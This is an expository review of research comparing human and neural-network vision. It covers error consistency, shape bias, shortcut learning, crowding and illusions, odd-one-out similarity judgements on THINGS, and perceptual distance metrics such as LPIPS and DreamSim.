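Most studies have nevertheless reported κ without a margin of error. In a 2025 paper, Klein and colleagues calculated one by bootstrapping. A program draws a new set of images at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates κ again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, which is roughly the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data.

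Klein and colleagues applied this method to the 2021 data and to Brain-Score. They found that the general gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant, so a ranking of models by κ often reflects chance. Accuracy alone should also produce part of the gap between people and models, because people's accuracies are closer to one another's than to the models'.

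For the 2021 data, κ between two people averages about 0.39. This serves as a noise ceiling, the best agreement any model could reach given how much people differ. LAION-C has no such figure because only one person answered for each image, so its κ values can't show how close the models came to the agreement between two people.

### Would a shorter look make people err like networks?

People and networks may get different images wrong because feedback and memory change people's answers late in processing. Networks predict activity in the visual cortex quite well, so they could still be good models of the first sweep of processing, before those changes. The 2026 study by Klein and colleagues calls this the "reconciliation hypothesis" because it would explain how networks can predict brain activity and still make different errors from people. If it is right, agreement between people and networks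 should peak at some short viewing time, before the later processing has had much effect.

Participants saw each image for one of six durations between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a high-contrast mask for 200 milliseconds. They had to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen within 800 milliseconds of the image disappearing. The median response came 694 milliseconds after the image appeared, compared with 863 in the 2021 experiments, where people used a mouse. Each participant completed 5,760 trials, and the researchers compared the answers with those of ten networks.

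They also inspected about 8,000 photographs by hand for the new study and removed any with a wrong or doubtful label. Of the 3,259 undistorted photographs shown to people in the earlier experiments, 788 had been misclassified by at least one person, and at least 74 of those 788 (9%) had ambiguous labels. After the inspection, the networks scored between 98.2% and 100%, which left too few errors to calculate a reliable κ, so the researchers added noise to some photographs and blurred others.

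After 17 milliseconds, people recognized images correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 267 milliseconds, their accuracy reached 94.7% on clean photographs, 90.8% on noisy ones and 87.0% on blurred ones.

The early peak did not appear. At 8.3 milliseconds people were guessing, and κ between people and networks was about zero. It rose with viewing time and then levelled off, never exceeding 0.4, the value known from earlier work with longer viewing times. From 17 milliseconds on, people agreed more with one another than with the networks. This comparison is more informative than the change in κ with viewing time, because guessing at short durations lowers κ for any pair of observers.

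The results count against the reconciliation hypothesis, although they don't rule out all feedback. Tapping a highlighted button took people 367 milliseconds on its own, which left about 300 milliseconds for everything else. A signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the brain area that recognises objects, so Klein and colleagues estimate that any feedback had at most about 200 milliseconds to act. That is short but leaves room for some feedback, and they say only a method such as recording brain activity could settle the question.

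The study supports the older results in two other ways. The gap between people and networks doesn't depend on the 200-millisecond viewing time that Geirhos and colleagues chose, and faulty labels don't explain why people share errors. When the researchers removed doubtful images from the undistorted part of the 2021 data, average κ between people fell only from 0.43 to 0.40, well within the noise.

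The result may not extend to all kinds of image. The team chose noise and blur because these impair networks more than people. They cite a 2021 study by Jang and colleagues in which networks did worse with noise that is independent at each pixel, while people did worse with noise correlated between neighbouring pixels.

The choice of photographs can also change κ between the same two observers. κ between ResNet-50 and the network CLIP-ViT was 0.67 on clean images that ResNet-50 had not seen in training, but 0 on images from its training set, even though both sets contained more than 1,000 photographs. Heavy noise or blur removed this difference. Error consistency therefore describes two observers on a particular set of images, and a single value for "people and networks" does not show a good deal of the variation.

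### Comparing distortions by how hard people find them

The strength settings of different distortions have no common scale, so there is no obvious way to compare an amount of blur with a loss of contrast. Xu and colleagues grade distortions across the whole range by how much each one lowers human accuracy. Hu and colleagues also used human accuracy, but to find the point at which people start to fail.

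They first convert each person's accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The difficulty score of a distorted condition is then

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without distortion) / standard deviation without distortion.

Suppose people's accuracy falls from 95% on clean images to 80% in noise. The logits are about 2.94 and 1.39. If the standard deviation on clean images is 0.5, Δ is about −3.1. Any other distortion with a score of −3.1 counts as equally hard, even if it looks completely different.

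A statistical procedure sorted the conditions into four groups by their scores. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on clean images. The next two groups were moderately and severely difficult. In the hardest group, people performed at chance, and Xu and colleagues leave that group out when they compare models.

The models that looked most human-like varied by group. Xu and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image, with vision transformers, which split it into patches and relate the patches to each other. They also tested networks such as CLIP that were trained on images with captions. They divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people on the same images.

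| Difficulty for people | Models whose errors were closest to people's |
|---|---|
| Moderate | Caption-trained and convolutional networks, ahead of transformers |
| Severe | Caption-trained networks and transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |

Pooling all difficulty levels in a benchmark would hide this reversal. The reversal could also depend partly on accuracy, because dividing by human agreement doesn't correct for a difference in accuracy between a model and people. Under strong blur or noise, the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero, and a network reduced to guessing would score near zero whatever strategy it used on easier images. The order under moderate difficulty is harder to explain this way, since the transformers made less human-like errors even though they were often at least as accurate.

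### Which wrong answer they give

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a boat, they count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers chose the same wrong category on images that both had missed. At very low contrast, people agreed strongly about which images were hard but rarely gave the same wrong answer. Under moderate distortion, several models came close to the human level on this measure, so some misleading cues seem to affect people and models alike.

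Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, look at the direction of confusions. For example, an observer may mistake cats for dogs much more often than dogs for cats. With 16 categories there are 120 pairs. "Breadth" is the share of pairs in which the two directions differ at all, and "strength" is the average size of the difference in those pairs.

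In the 2018 data, people had weak leanings across many pairs (a breadth of 71% and a strength of 4.2 percentage points), while networks had strong leanings in fewer pairs (a breadth of 54% and a strength of 14.1 points). The networks' errors also tended to fall into a few categories, and the most common of these changed more from one distortion to the next than it did for people.

The difference in strength is better established than the difference in breadth. Each individual had a lower strength than any of the standard networks. Breadth depends on the amount of data, because even a tiny difference between the two directions counts, and such differences are more likely to appear with more answers. One person's breadth was lower than that of several people pooled, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of trials.

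Training on noise reduced the strength of the networks' pattern to 3.0 points or less, below the human level, but its breadth stayed at 50% to 58%, so the pattern still differed from the human one. The models that score highest on error consistency, including CLIP, also had narrower and more lopsided confusions than people. A model can thus miss many of the images people miss and still give quite different wrong answers.

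A companion study, *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), uses confusions to estimate how a system loses information as images get worse. It treats the system's answers as messages sent through a noisy channel and calculates how much information they must carry to keep the severity of errors below a given level. The resulting curve is smooth if the system fails gradually and bends sharply if it fails abruptly. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its curve was steeper and bent more sharply. Vision transformers as a group had curves that bent about as sharply as people's.

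These curves are less direct evidence than the confusions themselves, because the method must first estimate the system's penalty for each confusion from the same errors it is meant to explain. Caglar and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of penalties could fit the same answers, and they claim to recover only a few summary features of the curve.

### The dispute over shape bias

Shape bias is another way to test what a model bases its answers on. Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of these images that an observer classifies by shape rather than texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of about 96% for people. Standard networks chose the texture far more often than people did, and many researchers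 concluded that networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that a forced choice between conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network depends on each one. A network might follow the elephant skin when cues conflict but rely mostly on outlines in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and measured how well people and networks still recognised the images. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of an object's small parts. Newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably.

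The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the response when cues conflict, and people and standard networks clearly differ there. The suppression test measures which cue's removal most harms a network's performance, so it bears more directly on ordinary photographs. However, an image without texture is also unfamiliar, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. The claim that networks recognise everyday objects mainly by texture now needs stronger evidence than cue-conflict images can provide.

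A high shape bias isn't strong evidence of human-like vision. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues, in which blurring an ordinary classifier's input images reproduced part of the shape bias that others had credited to generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them. Blur removes fine texture, so the classifier has to rely more on other features, such as shape.

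Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks of a single design, varying the balance between learning to label images and learning what images look like. They compared the networks with people on six tests, including shape bias and error consistency. On every test, a network trained on a mixture of the two goals came closer to people than networks trained on either alone.

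## Whether comparisons should stay with object recognition

Accuracy, error consistency and shape bias are all measured on the same task, choosing a category name for a picture. Some researchers consider this the best task for comparing people and machines. Others object that a machine can get the names right for the wrong reasons, and that people use vision for much more than naming things.

### The case for staying

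Object recognition has practical advantages, such as clear answers and plentiful human data, and it is arguably also a fair basis for comparison. Wichmann and Geirhos, who restrict their 2023 review to core object recognition, point out that networks are at their best on this task. It also tests supporters' claim that the networks are models of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that handles object recognition. If a network differs from people even here, its supporters can't object that the task was unsuited to it.

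Restricting the comparison to core object recognition also limits the scope of the 2023 conclusion that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of this ability. Such a model has to reproduce a short list of well-established findings, which show that people recognise objects quickly despite changes in orientation and lighting, partial occlusion and moderate noise.

Even so narrow a task can reveal large differences. In one study they describe, researchers searched for the viewpoints that eight networks found hardest. The networks typically named 70% to 80% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly, but most fell below 20% on these viewpoints and the best stayed below 50%. The examples that the study printed are easy for people. (These networks are now old. By 2024 Gemini 1.5 Flash could name objects in unusual poses about as well as people with unlimited time.)

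Wichmann and Geirhos then imagine a test set of only adversarial examples and slightly unusual viewpoints. People would name most of the images correctly, while the networks of the time could score zero. Someone could also collect distorted images that networks name well and people name badly. Neither collection could exist if people and networks recognised objects in the same way.

A researcher who wants to show that a network doesn't recognise objects as people do may therefore never need to test it on anything but object recognition. But even if the network named objects exactly as people do, that would be weak evidence about how it judges distances or surfaces. Wichmann and Geirhos themselves hope that the field will move on to visual perception in general.

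### What a category name leaves out

A network can learn to name objects correctly by using a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in one collection of images but isn't part of the object. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers added a single pixel, or a small cloud of pixels, to photographs in a way that matched the category. Networks learned to sort the photographs by the added pixels instead of the objects, even when a person could hardly see the pixel.

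Ordinary photographs contain shortcuts too. Photographers often shoot animals in sharp focus against a blurred background, and Wichmann and Geirhos cite work showing that this blur can indicate that a photograph contains an animal. They also discuss BagNet, which processes images in small patches and so cannot encode an object's overall shape. It still behaved much like several standard networks on ImageNet photographs, including in its errors. A good ImageNet score is therefore no evidence that a network encodes how an object's parts fit together.

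Other visual abilities can also be separate from naming. Some people with brain damage can't identify an object but can still reach for it and handle it. Others stop seeing things that move, yet recognise the same things when they are still. These cases suggest that the brain handles several visual tasks at least partly separately, so a score for naming doesn't measure the other abilities. Healthy people also separate figures from background before they recognise what is in a scene, and can tell that an object is present before they know what it is.

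Bowers and colleagues suspect that training on category names is the wrong route to human-like vision. They think the visual system uses the image on the retina as evidence about the objects that produced it, because knowing an object's real shape and position helps with grasping, moving about and reasoning as well as naming. A network trained on labels needs only to tell the categories apart, and human vision did not evolve for that purpose alone. This argument gives a reason to expect differences between such networks and human vision, but they accept that it can't establish them, and they turn to experiments.

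Much of their evidence concerns configural shape, the way an object's parts fit together as a whole. In 2018 Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes of objects, such as a camel, in two ways. Making the outline jagged destroyed the small details of the contour but kept the overall shape. Cutting up the silhouette and rearranging the pieces kept most of the details but destroyed the overall shape. The networks did worse with the jagged outlines, while people did worse with the rearranged pieces. This fits Burgert and colleagues' later finding that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

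A related test used figures made of short lines. The experimenters changed each figure either by moving one line from above to below the line it touched, or by moving two lines while keeping every such relation the same. Although the second change altered more pixels, people often mistook the resulting figure for the original, which they rarely did after the first change. Networks mistook both kinds of changed figure for the original, even after training on such relations.

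Baker and Elder reported in 2022 that ResNet-50, VGG-19, a version of CORnet and a vision transformer all failed to match people on configural shape. They concluded that "humans rely profoundly on configural cues, networks do not". That may already be out of date as a claim about networks in general. Replying to Bowers and colleagues on behalf of the Brain-Score benchmark, James DiCarlo and six co-authors wrote that some networks come within the noise ceiling on Baker and Elder's data, meaning they match people about as well as people match one another. Whether this shows that those networks use configural shape depends on how the score treats the pictures with disrupted shapes.

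### Predicting answers or testing an explanation

Bowers and colleagues distinguish two kinds of experiment for comparing a network with people. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers collect responses to a varied set of images and score how well the network predicts them overall. In a controlled experiment, they change one property of the images and check whether the change affects the network as it affects people. Brain-Score includes the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, which changed images in controlled ways, but it averages the results across those changes.

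An invented example shows what an average can hide.

| Silhouettes | People's accuracy (invented) | Network's accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 90% | 65% |
| Pieces rearranged | 40% | 65% |
| Average | 65% | 65% |

The averages match perfectly, but the network is insensitive to how the pieces fit together. Brain-Score's measures are more detailed than average accuracy because they compare responses image by image or by broad viewing condition. Even so, any single total can combine conditions where the match is good with conditions where it is poor.

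Good predictions can also come from a different mechanism. In a 2022 study, Dujmović and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs by a small patch of added pixels, then measured whether the network and neurons in the monkey ventral stream treated the same pairs of images as similar. By deliberately placing the patches to produce a match, they made the network match the monkeys about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs. A high score therefore doesn't rule out that a network relies on such a shortcut, but because the match was designed, the study doesn't show that ordinary networks do.

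Bowers and colleagues adopt the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo's account of testing. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Mayo states that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was unlikely to expose the claim's flaws. An average of 65% for both observers is therefore poor evidence that both use shape, because a network insensitive to shape could produce it.

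More than 20 commentaries appeared with the 2022 article by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, who replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. Several commentators had read the article as a call to abandon neural networks. Bowers and colleagues reject this reading because they had listed modified networks among four approaches worth pursuing. They also agree with most commentators that better training images and different training goals may bring networks closer to people.

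A sharper disagreement concerns models that can't process photographs at all. Spratling thinks a model of vision must at least be able to process images, and Love and Mok dismiss older psychological models as toys built for toy problems. Bowers and colleagues respond with examples such as JIM, a 1992 network that recognises only simple line drawings but reproduces people's sensitivity to how an object's parts relate. They think a model must explain findings, and that handling photographs is a bonus. Both sides have a point, because they want different things from a model. JIM can explain an effect that standard networks don't reproduce, but nobody can check whether its mechanism would work on a photograph of a cluttered street.

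Golan and 14 co-authors defend a mixture of methods. They argue that controlled experiments answer specific questions but build in the experimenter's assumptions and may miss how hard vision is under realistic conditions. Large collections of natural images let researchers test many models on realistic material but may not reveal which mechanism is at work. Bowers and colleagues reply that natural collections carry hidden assumptions too, and that an experiment either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or doesn't.

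That reply is right about a single experiment but less convincing about a benchmark, which can include many controlled experiments and report the effect of each change alongside the total score. Bowers and colleagues ask Brain-Score to do this with Baker and Elder's images, and they have built their own collection of controlled tests, MindSet: Vision. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers welcomes a recent Brain-Score contest for tests that make models fail. He adds that two machine-learning conferences have rejected MindSet: Vision a total of three times, and quotes a reviewer who could not see how the results would help improve the models. This is only his account, but the reviewer's complaint makes sense for an engineer who wants a remedy, and much less for a scientist who wants to know whether a claim is true.

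Controlled experiments can also produce successes. Bowers and colleagues accept that networks trained on ImageNet respond to many of the "non-accidental" features of shape that psychologists consider important. These are features that rarely arise by chance from one viewpoint, such as parallel lines. The finding had surprised them, and they then reproduced it themselves.

### Clutter, illusions and what a machine should share with people

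Researchers who compare human and machine vision beyond object recognition have to decide which features of human vision a machine should reproduce. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that this is often unclear, which makes the comparisons hard to interpret. If nobody knows whether a good model should show some effect, the effect's absence can't count against a model. They consider crowding a fair test, but not visual illusions.

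Crowding is the difficulty of recognising something when other things surround it. An X in the corner of one's eye is easy to read alone and much harder to read among other letters. According to Bouma's law, neighbours interfere only when their distance from the target is less than about half the target's distance from the centre of gaze. For a letter 10 degrees from the centre, that means neighbours within about 5 degrees.

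Sometimes, however, adding more neighbours makes the target easier to see. In one experiment, people judged whether the upper of two vertical lines stood slightly to the left or right of the lower one. A square around the lines made this much harder. People did better when a row of squares was added on either side, though not as well as with the lines alone. Bowers and colleagues suggest that people group the squares and treat the lines separately from them. This effect, called uncrowding, can occur even when the extra shapes lie outside Bouma's window.

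Standard networks have trouble reproducing uncrowding because they combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, so extra shapes can only dilute the information about the target. A network with an added stage that separates objects from one another can show uncrowding, so the test both rules out some designs and suggests how to fix them. Lonnqvist and colleagues would reject any model that fails to show crowding and uncrowding, because objects rarely appear alone and every successful recogniser has to deal with clutter. They make an exception for one feature of human crowding, which is that a neighbour on the far side of the target interferes more than one nearer the centre of gaze, probably because light receptors are spread unevenly in the eye. Since the models leave out that unevenness on purpose, they needn't reproduce its effects.

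The argument works for models of human vision but not for machines in general. Every recogniser has to cope with clutter, but not with the same difficulty as people. A car camera that reads a road sign equally well with or without other signs around it lacks human crowding, which is an advantage. Lonnqvist and colleagues come close to saying this when they recommend studying networks as a separate visual species. On that approach, a network's failure to show human crowding is a clue about which abilities recognition requires. For example, vision scientists had long disagreed about whether recognising an object requires separating it from its surroundings first, and standard networks show that it doesn't.

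Lonnqvist and colleagues give several reasons against using illusions as a test. Scientists mostly don't know why illusions occur, or whether they are faults or useful features of the visual system. People differ widely in how strongly an illusion affects them, and some don't experience certain illusions at all. A person's result on one illusion also poorly predicts their result on another. Results for networks vary just as much. In one study, small networks showed several classic illusions but not the gradient illusion, while larger and more advanced ones showed the gradient illusion but little of the others.

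Differences between people are the weakest of these reasons, because people also differ in which ordinary objects they find hard, and a noise ceiling allows for that. Lonnqvist and colleagues accept that a modeller could handle variation between people one illusion at a time, but their main worry is that nobody knows which illusions matter.

But an effect can be useful even when its cause is unknown. Bowers and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Storrs and colleagues of how people misjudge gloss. Networks that had learned from images without labels made human-like misjudgements, while networks trained with labels did not. Storrs and colleagues suggest that people may also learn to see gloss without labels. The illusion helped to produce this explanation, which couldn't have happened if researchers had waited for an explanation before testing networks.

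A network can produce the same illusion as people for a different reason. A network trained for prediction reproduced the "rotating snakes", a still picture that seems to turn. Funke and colleagues point out that people see the movement only because of blinks and small eye movements, which the network doesn't have, so the cause must be different. A count of the illusions a network shares with people is therefore hard to interpret, though illusions are useful for testing a specific explanation, as in the gloss study. Outside the study of human vision, sharing illusions is usually a defect. For example, a camera that measures a steel beam should give the right length even if arrows are painted at the beam's ends.

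### Shortcuts in wider tasks

Shortcuts remain a problem in tasks other than naming objects. Funke and colleagues expected networks to struggle to tell closed outlines from open ones, since this seems to require following a line all the way round. Each image contained a main figure of three to nine straight black segments on a grey background, either closed or with a gap. It also contained distracting shapes of one or two segments.

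People saw two images in turn, chose the one with the closed figure, and were right 88.4% of the time. ResNet-50, already trained to recognise ImageNet photographs, was trained further on the new images and scored 99.95%. The higher score alone does not establish that the network had learned what "closed" means or judged it better than people.

Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 variations without further training. It performed well when the figures were curved or had more segments, and when the distracting shapes were removed. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines became thicker or thinner, or changed colour. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. The researchers expected people to manage the other variations too, but reported no human results for them.

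The researchers also trained BagNet-33, whose patches are too small to follow a long outline. It scored nearly 90%, so the task was largely solvable without a view of the whole outline, though it had seemed to require one. The images contained an unintended local clue. The segments of the distracting shapes were all about as long as a patch or longer, so a free end on a shorter segment had to belong to an open main figure.

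This doesn't prove that ResNet-50 used the same clue. When the distracting shapes also contained short segments, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well. How ResNet-50 solved the task remains unknown, and its failure with new line widths doesn't prove that it had learned nothing about closure.

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (2011) has 23 problems in which the solver has to find the rule that separates two groups of simple line images. Some rules concern position, while others concern whether two shapes are the same. In 2018, Kim and colleagues found that networks of up to six layers could learn the position rules but did badly on the sameness rules. A version with an attention mechanism did better. From the failure and this improvement, the team concluded that feedback processes such as attention and working memory were probably important for such reasoning.

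Funke and colleagues found that ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and no feedback connections, reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. It also needed far fewer training images than the million that Kim and colleagues had used. Feedback is therefore not necessary for solving these problems, though it may help a small network. With only 1,000 training images, ResNet-50 did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position. This gap isn't evidence that the network differs from people, because people come to the test with a lifetime of practice.

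Performance alone can't prove that a task requires feedback. If a network passes its output back through the same layer ten times, an engineer can replace the loop with ten copies of the layer in a row and get mathematically identical answers. Wichmann and Geirhos make the same point, and add that a single success, unlike a single failure, settles whether networks can do a task.

Success can be just as limited. Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, then tested them on new styles of drawing. Networks trained on irregular outlines failed with most other styles, such as arrows or plain lines. Some failed on a new style even after training on all the others. Bowers and colleagues consider the task trivial for people, who need no training on any of the styles. This result shows that a network can solve the 23 problems without grasping sameness. It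 doesn't revive the claim about feedback, because Puebla and Bowers tested a different question.

### Choosing a task

Whether a task can separate the competing explanations matters more than whether it involves naming objects. In Baker and colleagues' silhouette test, people and models only have to name an object, but the results reveal more about the use of shape than those from closed outlines that still contained the clue that BagNet-33 used. Object recognition is enough to test a claim about recognising objects, provided researchers vary the images in controlled ways. Claims that a machine has human-like vision in general, or that it can judge distance or guide a robot's hand, need other tasks as well.

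The experiments suggest several criteria for choosing a task:

- It tests the ability that the claim is about. For a robot that picks up cups, the distance and angle of the handle matter more than the word "cup".
- The researchers can say beforehand which result would count against the claim.
- They change one property at a time and report the effect of each change, not just a total.
- They measure people on the altered images too, instead of assuming that people would cope.
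- A deliberately limited system does badly. If a network that examines only small patches scores nearly as well as a full one, the task doesn't require a view of the whole.
- The test includes images that differ from the training images in ways that leave the answer the same, such as thicker lines or a new style of drawing.
- The task doesn't penalise a machine for lacking a human limitation, such as blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, unless the claim is that the machine models that limitation.
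- The researchers test networks of several sizes and designs before they attribute a failure to networks in general.

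## Comparing judgements of similarity

A person and a network may both name a fox, a cat and a starfish correctly and still differ on which two are most alike. A naming test only checks whether each name is right, so it can't detect this difference. Researchers therefore also compare people's and models' judgements of how similar images are.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The choice also shows which pair the participant finds most alike. People can instead rate the similarity of two images from 0 to 10, but one person's 7 may be another's 5.

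Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In 2020 Hebart and colleagues published 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 online workers, and the number of choices has since grown to 4.7 million. Some sets of three are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer. From 25 answers to each of 1,000 sets, the team estimated that no model could match people's individual choices more than about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

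A network can take this test without any instructions. For each image it computes a representation, a long list of numbers from which it would normally work out a category. Researchers usually take this list from one of the last layers and calculate how similar the three lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

*S*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖)

Here *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a list. The distance between two images is 1 − *S*. The two closest images form a pair, and the third is the network's odd one out.

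Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe a set with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture. An invented network with only two numbers per image shows how this can happen. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands, and few have such a clear meaning.)

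| Image | Furry animal (invented) | Sandy background (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 3 | 4 |
| Starfish | 0 | 5 |
| Cat | 5 | 0 |

‖*x*‖ is 5 for all three images, so the similarity of the fox and the starfish is (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / 25 = 0.80. It is 0.60 for the fox and the cat, and 0 for the starfish and the cat. The fox and the starfish are the closest pair, so the network picks the cat.

People don't always agree, so researchers often convert the similarities into probabilities. The probability that image *k* is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two images are:

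*P*(*k*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ/*T*) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ/*T*) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ/*T*) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ/*T*)]

The temperature *T* sets how often the network picks its top choice. At *T* = 1, the invented network picks the cat 44% of the time, the starfish 36% and the fox 20%. At *T* = 0.2, it picks the cat 72% of the time.

### Which networks agree with people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared the THINGS choices with those of a wide range of networks. Networks that were better at naming ImageNet photographs agreed with people hardly any more than the others did (the correlation was 0.099). The training goal and the training images affected agreement, while size and design made almost no difference. For example, networks with the same design, ResNet-50, but different training goals differed considerably in how well they agreed with people.

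The pattern was the same in two other datasets, for which people had placed similar images close together on a screen. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the odd-one-out task.

The team also tested whether a network's numbers contained the information needed to match people, even if that information had too little weight. They fitted a matrix *W*, a table of weights that rescales and mixes the numbers in each representation, to make the resulting choices match people's as often as possible. In the invented example, doubling the "furry animal" number raises the similarity of the fox and the cat to 0.83 and lowers that of the fox and the starfish to 0.55, so the network now picks the starfish.

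Re-weighting substantially improved agreement, even on images left out of the fitting. Networks trained on captions or on very large photo collections did best, at 60% to 61.5%. The caption-trained networks scored about the same although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap. These networks are now old. The team suggested adding other kinds of supervision during training, which led to later work that used human similarity judgements for training.

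### Training networks towards human similarity

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. Dogs and fish look different, but people group them as animals. In one ordinary network, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits, because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

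THINGS has too few images to retrain a large network directly. According to Lampinen and Greff, powerful networks quickly overfit to these images and forget much of what they had learned before. The team therefore used a method with three steps:

1. They made a "teacher" from SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on images with captions. They left the network itself unchanged and used THINGS to fit a matrix that re-weights its output. The teacher learned to match the estimated probability of each human choice, so it also learned which sets divide people. A penalty kept the matrix from distorting the original representations too much. Agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
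2. They used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into 500 clusters. A program then drew 10 million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave a probability for each possible choice.
3. They trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities. A second penalty kept each student's weights near their starting values, to preserve its earlier skills.

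The student models learned from a network that imitated people, so the researchers needed new human judgements to test them. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people for a dataset called Levels, with five answers for each set of three images. The images in a set came from three different categories (broad), from a single category (fine), or from two categories, with two images from one and one from the other (boundary).

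| Type of set | Agreement among people | Networks before training | Networks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The gains were largest for broad distinctions, as the team had predicted. On fine distinctions, the best network scored 62.9% both before and after.

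Some networks score higher than the agreement among people, but this doesn't mean they judge similarity better than people do. The networks' target was the majority choice, and the human figure is how often one person matched the majority of the others. A network that has learned the typical answer can match the majority more often than an individual with personal quirks.

The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad sets, training raised the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly beat the better untrained students, but did clearly worse than the trained ones. Google has since released newer models, so this doesn't show how current ones would do.

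Training on similarity also made the students more robust. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose for every student, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It also rose on all four BREEDS tests, which use different subgroups of a category for training and testing. When the students learned categories from one labelled image per category, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

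These before-and-after scores can't show how much of the gain came from human judgements, because the teacher had learned from a huge collection of captioned images and the students may have picked up some of that knowledge too. There is stronger evidence that the students' similarity judgements became more human-like. When a trained student disagreed with a baseline model that lacked the human alignment, every participant in a follow-up test agreed with the student more often than with the baseline.

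### Perceptual distance between near-identical images

The odd-one-out task usually compares different objects. Engineers who compress, repair or generate images instead need to know how different two versions of the same picture look. Counting changed pixels measures this poorly, so they use perceptual distances, which are formulas designed to give small values to pairs that people find alike.

LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the activity two images produce inside a neural network. BAPPS, the dataset behind it, contains about 484,000 human judgements, according to Chang Ortega and colleagues. In the main task, people saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) describes a second task that was meant to be more objective. For each pair, three people saw the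 original and one distorted version for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two images were the same. A good distance measure gives its smallest values to the pairs that people most often call the same.

DreamSim (2023) is designed to measure larger differences between images, such as changes in layout, pose or content. It combines representations from several networks and adjusts them to match human choices on about 20,000 sets of AI-generated images (*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, 2024). The distance is again 1 minus the cosine similarity.

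The right measure of similarity depends on the use. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) describes LPIPS as suited to compression, where slight damage matters. LPIPS is less suitable for pictures of a scene rendered from a new viewpoint, where a small camera shift changes many pixels but people still see the same objects in the same places. DreamSim may work better for these pictures.

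Networks also seem to represent the two kinds of similarity in different layers. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that final layers matched the odd-one-out choices best, whereas earlier studies had found that middle layers of small networks were best for judging distortions. *MAME*, a study of images that differ physically but look the same, found that people and networks agreed well on high-level features but less on low-level ones. A network that groups animals as people do may therefore still be poor at judging distortions such as slight blur.

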